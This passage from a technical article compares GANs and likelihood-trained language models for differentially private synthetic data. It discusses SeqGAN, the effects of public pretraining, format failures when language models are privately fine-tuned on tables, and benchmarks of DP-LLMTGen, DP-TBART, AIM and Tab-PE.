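where Yⁿ is the nth completed text. Suppose the text so far is "Great tacos and". If four completions after "cold" score 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, then Q is 0.65. If four completions after "purple" average 0.1, "purple" gets a Q of 0.1. The program then moves the generator's weights in the direction

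Σ_t Q(y_t) · ∇ log G(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

which pushes up the probability of "cold" 6.5 times as hard as that of "purple". No gradient has to pass through the drawn word.

SeqGAN's training signal is much poorer than that of likelihood training, which uses the correct next word at every position of every real text. SeqGAN has only a rough estimate for the words its generator drew, and that estimate depends on a discriminator that keeps changing. The method therefore starts with likelihood training on the real texts and adds the adversarial stage afterwards. Designs such as DPGAN add noise only to the discriminator's training, so they would leave this first stage without privacy protection. A private SeqGAN would need to use part of its privacy budget to train the generator on the real texts, or start the generator on public text instead.

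Researchers used GANs despite these difficulties because adversarial training avoids a problem called exposure bias. A language model trains on real text but generates by continuing its own, so one odd word can lead to more. A GAN's generator instead learns from the discriminator's scores of text it has generated. Several early papers reported that GANs produced better text than likelihood-trained models.

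*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Caccia and colleagues, 2018) points out that most of those papers measured quality and ignored variety. A generator that only repeats one good sentence can get a perfect score on such a test. One common benchmark uses text generated by a fixed neural network, which also scores how improbable a model's output is (lower is better). SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of four GANs scored 6.91, while an ordinary likelihood-trained model scored 9.40. Lowering that model's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.4 brought its score to 5.50, better than all the GANs. At 0.001 it scored 4.58 but wrote almost the same text every time.

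For a fairer test, Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at many temperatures and compared quality at equal variety. On real text, the likelihood-trained model beat the GANs at every level of variety, even though the researchers had tried 300 combinations of settings for their own GAN and only 50 for the likelihood-trained model. They concluded that exposure bias does less harm than the complications of training a GAN on words.

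The gap later narrowed a little. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) describes ScratchGAN, which did slightly better than likelihood training on a measure of global consistency but somewhat worse on local consistency. Its output also looked less varied on another measure.

These experiments mostly isolate the effect of the training objective, since none involved privacy or a language model pretrained on public text. Likelihood training did better even without noise. Noise would probably widen its lead, since Bie and colleagues found in experiments on images that noise upsets the balance between a GAN's two networks.

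### Pretraining helps most where the task is hard

Image benchmarks give a rough idea of how much pretraining adds. In Gong and colleagues' benchmark at ε = 10, switching from a GAN to an un-pretrained diffusion model, which like a language model trains only one network, raised accuracy by 15 points on clothing images and by 6 on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Public pretraining then added nothing on the clothing images but 33 points on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, the GAN beat the un-pretrained diffusion model on three datasets, so diffusion's steadier training objective doesn't guarantee better results when the noise is strong.

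Private text is probably more like CIFAR-10 than like the clothing images, because grammar and vocabulary are hard to learn from noisy gradients, and a model can learn both from public text. Tan and colleagues' small generator fits this pattern, since pretraining on public data helped it far more when its private training used noise than when it didn't.

Like language models and diffusion models, GANs can be pretrained, and Ponomareva and colleagues discuss fine-tuning them with DP. Comparing a pretrained language model with a GAN trained from scratch therefore can't separate the effect of the model type from the effect of pretraining.

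### The GANs already had fewer noisy weights

The number of trained weights is the weakest of the three explanations. In Bie and colleagues' GAN, only the discriminator's 1.72 million weights receive noise. Kurakin and colleagues trained about 20 million weights with LoRA, and Tan and colleagues trained all 1.5 billion weights of the largest GPT-2 and usually got better text than with LoRA. If having fewer noisy weights were the main advantage, it should have favored the GAN.

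Training fewer weights may help one language model do better than another, but it doesn't explain why language models would beat GANs. Kurakin and colleagues found LoRA, which trains fewer weights, far better than full fine-tuning. That is a reason to choose LoRA once a data holder has settled on a language model.

### Why private fine-tuning breaks a table

Tables allow the most direct comparison, because researchers have tried both GANs and language models on the same records. To use a language model, they write each row as a sentence, such as "age is 32, sex is female, income is >50K", fine-tune the model on these sentences, sample new ones and convert them back into rows. Without differential privacy, language models used this way have done better than GANs.

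Fine-tuning a language model with differential privacy can fail completely. Tran and Xiong (2024), in *Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on the Adult census table at ε = 1 and found that its output never followed the required format.

A row is usable only if every column name, comma and value is in its place. If a row takes 60 tokens and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, 55% of the rows are usable, but at 95% only 5% are. One missing comma among 200 tokens can make a row unusable while barely changing the training loss, which is an average over tokens. In a run at ε = 8, the share of usable rows reached about 40% during the second pass over the data and then fell, even though perplexity kept improving.

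Afonja, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DP-2Stage*, blame the way DP-SGD uses its privacy budget. DP-SGD clips and adds noise to the gradient of the whole sentence, including column names and punctuation, which are the same in every row and rarely secret. Much the same happens when the loss covers a conditioning prefix, which the user will supply anyway.

Shuffling the columns makes the problem worse under DP. Non-private methods often write the columns in a new order on every pass so that the model doesn't learn false patterns from their position. Adult has 15 columns, which can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways. The model can't predict which column comes next, and this adds ln(15!), or about 28, to the loss of every row. Training can't remove this part of the loss, but its gradients still count towards the clipping limit. Afonja and colleagues got better results with a fixed order under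 DP, and with shuffling without DP.

Both teams' remedy is to teach the format first, on rows that need no protection:

1. Make or find a table that contains no private records.
2. Fine-tune the model on it without noise, until the model reliably writes complete rows.
3. Continue on the private table with DP-SGD.

Tran and Xiong fill the practice table with random values. The column names, categories and number ranges must be right, but a row can combine values implausibly, such as an age of 19 and a doctorate. After this practice, nearly all the rows the model generated at ε = 1 followed the format. The random table uses no privacy budget only if the names and ranges are public. If the data holder takes the highest income from the private table, that number needs protection too.

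Afonja and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on either a random table or an unrelated public one, such as airline records, before fine-tuning it privately on the target table, such as census data. The public table requires no knowledge of the private one. Across three datasets, this two-stage method raised the F1 score of classifiers trained on the synthetic data by 12% to 25% compared with direct private fine-tuning. The match to single-column distributions improved by only 1% to 3%. The random table also made generation up to 21 times as fast. However, direct private fine-tuning is a weak baseline, and Afonja and colleagues stress that private fine-tuning on tables remains difficult.

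### DP-LLMTGen against GANs and noisy counts

Tran and Xiong's full method, DP-LLMTGen, also changes the loss in the private stage. It gives the tokens of the format a weight of 1 − α and those of the actual values a weight of α:

L = (1 − α) · L_format + α · L_values.

Setting α = 0.5 gives ordinary training. Higher values produced better tables, but at α = 1, where the format no longer affects training, many more rows were broken.

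If the true value is 10.0, the ordinary loss can treat 10.1 and 99.9 as equally wrong, so DP-LLMTGen also adds a penalty based on the squared distance between the true and predicted numbers. In the paper's formula, though, the predicted number comes from the most probable tokens, and selecting them is the kind of discrete choice that blocks the gradient in text GANs. Unless the software handles this differently, the penalty can't affect the weights. It's unclear from the results whether it does. On a table of numerical columns at ε = 1, the error in single columns rose slightly with the penalty, from 0.064 to 0.069, while the error in groups of three fell from 0.287 to 0.277.

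Tran and Xiong compared DP-LLMTGen with three GANs (DPGAN, DP-CTGAN and PATE-CTGAN) and three methods that fit a table to noisy statistics (RAP, RAP++ and GSD). They used five tables with 388 to about 48,000 rows, at ε = 0.5 and 1. DP-LLMTGen did best in most cases. On Adult and a bank's records, it matched the distributions of single columns and groups of columns about 15% better than the other methods, and only RAP++ came close.

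The GANs did better than the language model in one respect: they more accurately reproduced relationships among many columns of the numerical table. A good statistical match didn't always make a synthetic table useful. On shipping records at ε = 1, DP-LLMTGen matched the column distributions better than GSD, but a classifier trained on its output had an AUC below 0.5, compared with 0.69 for GSD.

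The results support the claim that a language model can beat plain private GANs on tabular data. They provide little evidence about whether it beats the best marginal-based methods, because the comparison left out AIM, the strongest of these in earlier benchmarks.

In another experiment, Tran and Xiong replaced the column names in Adult with "Feature-1", "Feature-2" and so on, and the synthetic tables got worse. The rows held the same information, so the model must have been using what it had learned in pretraining about words like "occupation" and "sex". A GAN can't do this because it doesn't take column names as input.

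Memorised rows are unlikely to explain this advantage. When Tran and Xiong asked Llama 2 to fill in missing values in Adult and the bank records, it did about as well as random guessing. GPT-4 did much better, which suggests that those public tables were in its training data. Anyone repeating the experiment with a newer model would need to run the same check.

They also found that the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters produced better tables than the one with 13 billion. They suggest that the smaller model benefits from less noise, because at the same LoRA rank it trains 8 million weights while the larger one trains 13 million. But at the same noise level, the larger model's noise vector would be only about 27% longer. The settings used for both models may instead have suited the smaller one better.

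### A transformer without public pretraining

*DP-TBART* (Castellon, Bloniarz and colleagues, 2023) avoids the format problem in a different way. It uses a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but the vocabulary consists of table values instead of words. A row is written as "32, female, >50K", with the columns in a fixed order. At each step, the program rules out every value that belongs to another column, so it can't produce a broken row. The drawback is that the model can't use column names or any other knowledge from public text.

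This makes DP-TBART useful for judging the training objective. Like DP-CTGAN, it has no public pretraining, and both were trained on the same ten datasets at ε = 1. DP-HFlow, a third kind of neural generator, also trains by likelihood. The table gives averages, and higher is better. In the third row, 0.5 would mean that a classifier can't tell synthetic records from real ones.

| Measure | AIM | DP-TBART | DP-HFlow | DP-CTGAN |
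|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match of numerical columns | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Match of categorical columns | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty of spotting synthetic rows | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| F1 of a later classifier | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

DP-TBART beat DP-CTGAN on every measure without using public text, which is the clearest sign so far that likelihood training has an advantage of its own under DP. But DP-HFlow, which is also trained on likelihood, matched the categorical columns less closely than the GAN did, so the objective can't fully explain DP-TBART's lead. DP-TBART also sorts numbers into 100 bins, which DP-CTGAN does not, and its developers studied how learning rate, batch size and clipping affect it. Bie and colleagues' results with DPGAN suggest that a GAN can also improve a great deal when its training settings are studied this carefully.

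AIM beat all the neural methods on these tables. Castellon and colleagues therefore looked for data on which a marginal-based method should fail, and worked out why it would. Suppose a method knows the exact counts for every group of M columns and nothing else. Its safest guess is the most random distribution Q that fits those counts. If the true distribution is P, the remaining error is

H(Q) − H(P),

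where H is the entropy, a measure of randomness.

In a table with three columns of zeros and ones, the first two might be fair coin tosses and the third 1 exactly when they differ. Any two columns then look like independent coin tosses, with each of the four combinations in a quarter of the rows. A method that counts only pairs will therefore generate three independent columns, with an entropy of 3 bits. The real table has an entropy of 2 bits, because the first two columns determine the third. The error is 1 bit, half the generated rows are impossible in the real table, and more data or a larger ε won't help. Counting all three columns together would fix this, but the number of groups to count and the number of cells in each grow quickly with group size.

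For a practical test, Castellon and colleagues used every string of 20 brackets in which each opening bracket has a matching closing one. A random string of 20 brackets has a 1.6% chance of being valid. At ε = 1, 52% of AIM's strings were valid, compared with 80% of DP-TBART's.

They also cut Wikipedia articles into pieces of 50 characters and treated each character as a column. GPT-2 assigned DP-TBART's output a perplexity of 2,945, compared with 3,948 for AIM's and 2,334 for DP-TBART's without noise. DP-TBART's output was closer to English than AIM's, but none of the three was close to readable prose. Text is an extreme case of data whose meaning depends on many positions at once, so counting combinations of values in a few columns can't replace a language model there. Modeling many columns together rarely helps on ordinary tables. On Adult, DP-TBART's rows became consistently harder than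 AIM's to tell from real ones only at ε above 1,000, which is far too high for a useful privacy guarantee.

### Tab-PE needs no model at all

Capturing complex dependencies between columns doesn't necessarily require a language model either. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026) adapts private evolution to tables under the name Tab-PE. The method starts from random rows and makes small random changes to them, adding noise to numbers and redrawing some categories. Noisy votes from the private rows then select among the results, as in Aug-PE. Because each vote compares whole rows, the selection can favor combinations of many columns that counts over a few columns would not reveal.

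The paper's stress test extends the coin example. The label depends on whether an even or odd number of features are positive, so a classifier that misses even one feature can't predict it better than chance. With five features at ε = 1, a classifier trained on Tab-PE's rows reached an AUC of about 0.8, while classifiers trained on the output of AIM and five other methods did no better than chance.

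Two real tables showed a similar pattern. The figures are the percentage accuracy of a classifier trained on each kind of data at ε = 1.

| Training data | Artificial Characters | Person Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 80.8 | 78.0 |
| Tab-PE | 49.4 | 63.7 |
| GSD | 40.4 | 56.5 |
| AIM | 23.2 | 59.5 |

Tab-PE still loses about 31 points on the first table. On ordinary tables it is about 1% less accurate than AIM but runs up to 28 times as fast. Tran and colleagues assume that the number of rows with each label is public, but report similar results without this assumption.

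On MNIST, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels and treated as a table with 196 columns, Tab-PE's output gave 54% accuracy at ε = 1, and two methods based on noisy statistics were close to guessing. Bie and colleagues' private GAN got 81% on full-size MNIST at the same ε. The set-ups differ, but an image GAN has an advantage because its design takes into account which pixels are neighbours. So a GAN whose design fits the data can still be a better choice than a general method for tables.

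The Tab-PE experiments include neither a GAN nor a language model, but the paper describes transformers and language models as closer to marginal-based methods than GANs are, though still behind them. Tran and Xiong, who co-wrote it, had assessed language models more favorably in DP-LLMTGen two years earlier.

### The missing experiment

Some researchers avoid the comparison because the methods don't have equal access to public data. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* leaves language models out of its tests because nobody outside the developers knows exactly what they trained on, which could make the comparison unfair. Its own method, MargNet, trains a neural generator to match noisy counts, without an opposing network or public pretraining. It alternates between measuring new counts with noise and training on all the counts so far. Only choosing and measuring the counts uses privacy budget, so training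 can run for as long as necessary. MargNet did best in most settings on tables where most columns are strongly related. Noisy gradients may therefore have contributed as much as GANs themselves to the poor results of older neural methods.

To separate the effect of public pretraining from that of the model type, researchers would need to train a GAN and a language model on the same private documents, each with and without public pretraining. The GAN's generator and the language model could be the same transformer, and the pretrained GAN's discriminator would also need pretraining on the same public text. All four versions should have the same ε and privacy unit, a similar number of weights trained with noise, and an equal number of trial runs. The private documents should be newer than the public text so that they don't appear in the pretraining data.

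If the pretrained GAN came close to the pretrained language model, public data would explain most of the difference. If the language model won both with and without pretraining, the training objective would matter in its own right. Parts of this experiment already exist. For tables, DP-TBART and DP-CTGAN roughly correspond to the language model and the GAN without pretraining, and the image benchmark includes a GAN without pretraining and diffusion models with and without it. The important missing case is the pretrained GAN. It would probably still lose on text, because text GANs did worse than likelihood-trained models even without privacy noise, but the size of the remaining difference would show how much of the language models' success comes from public text.
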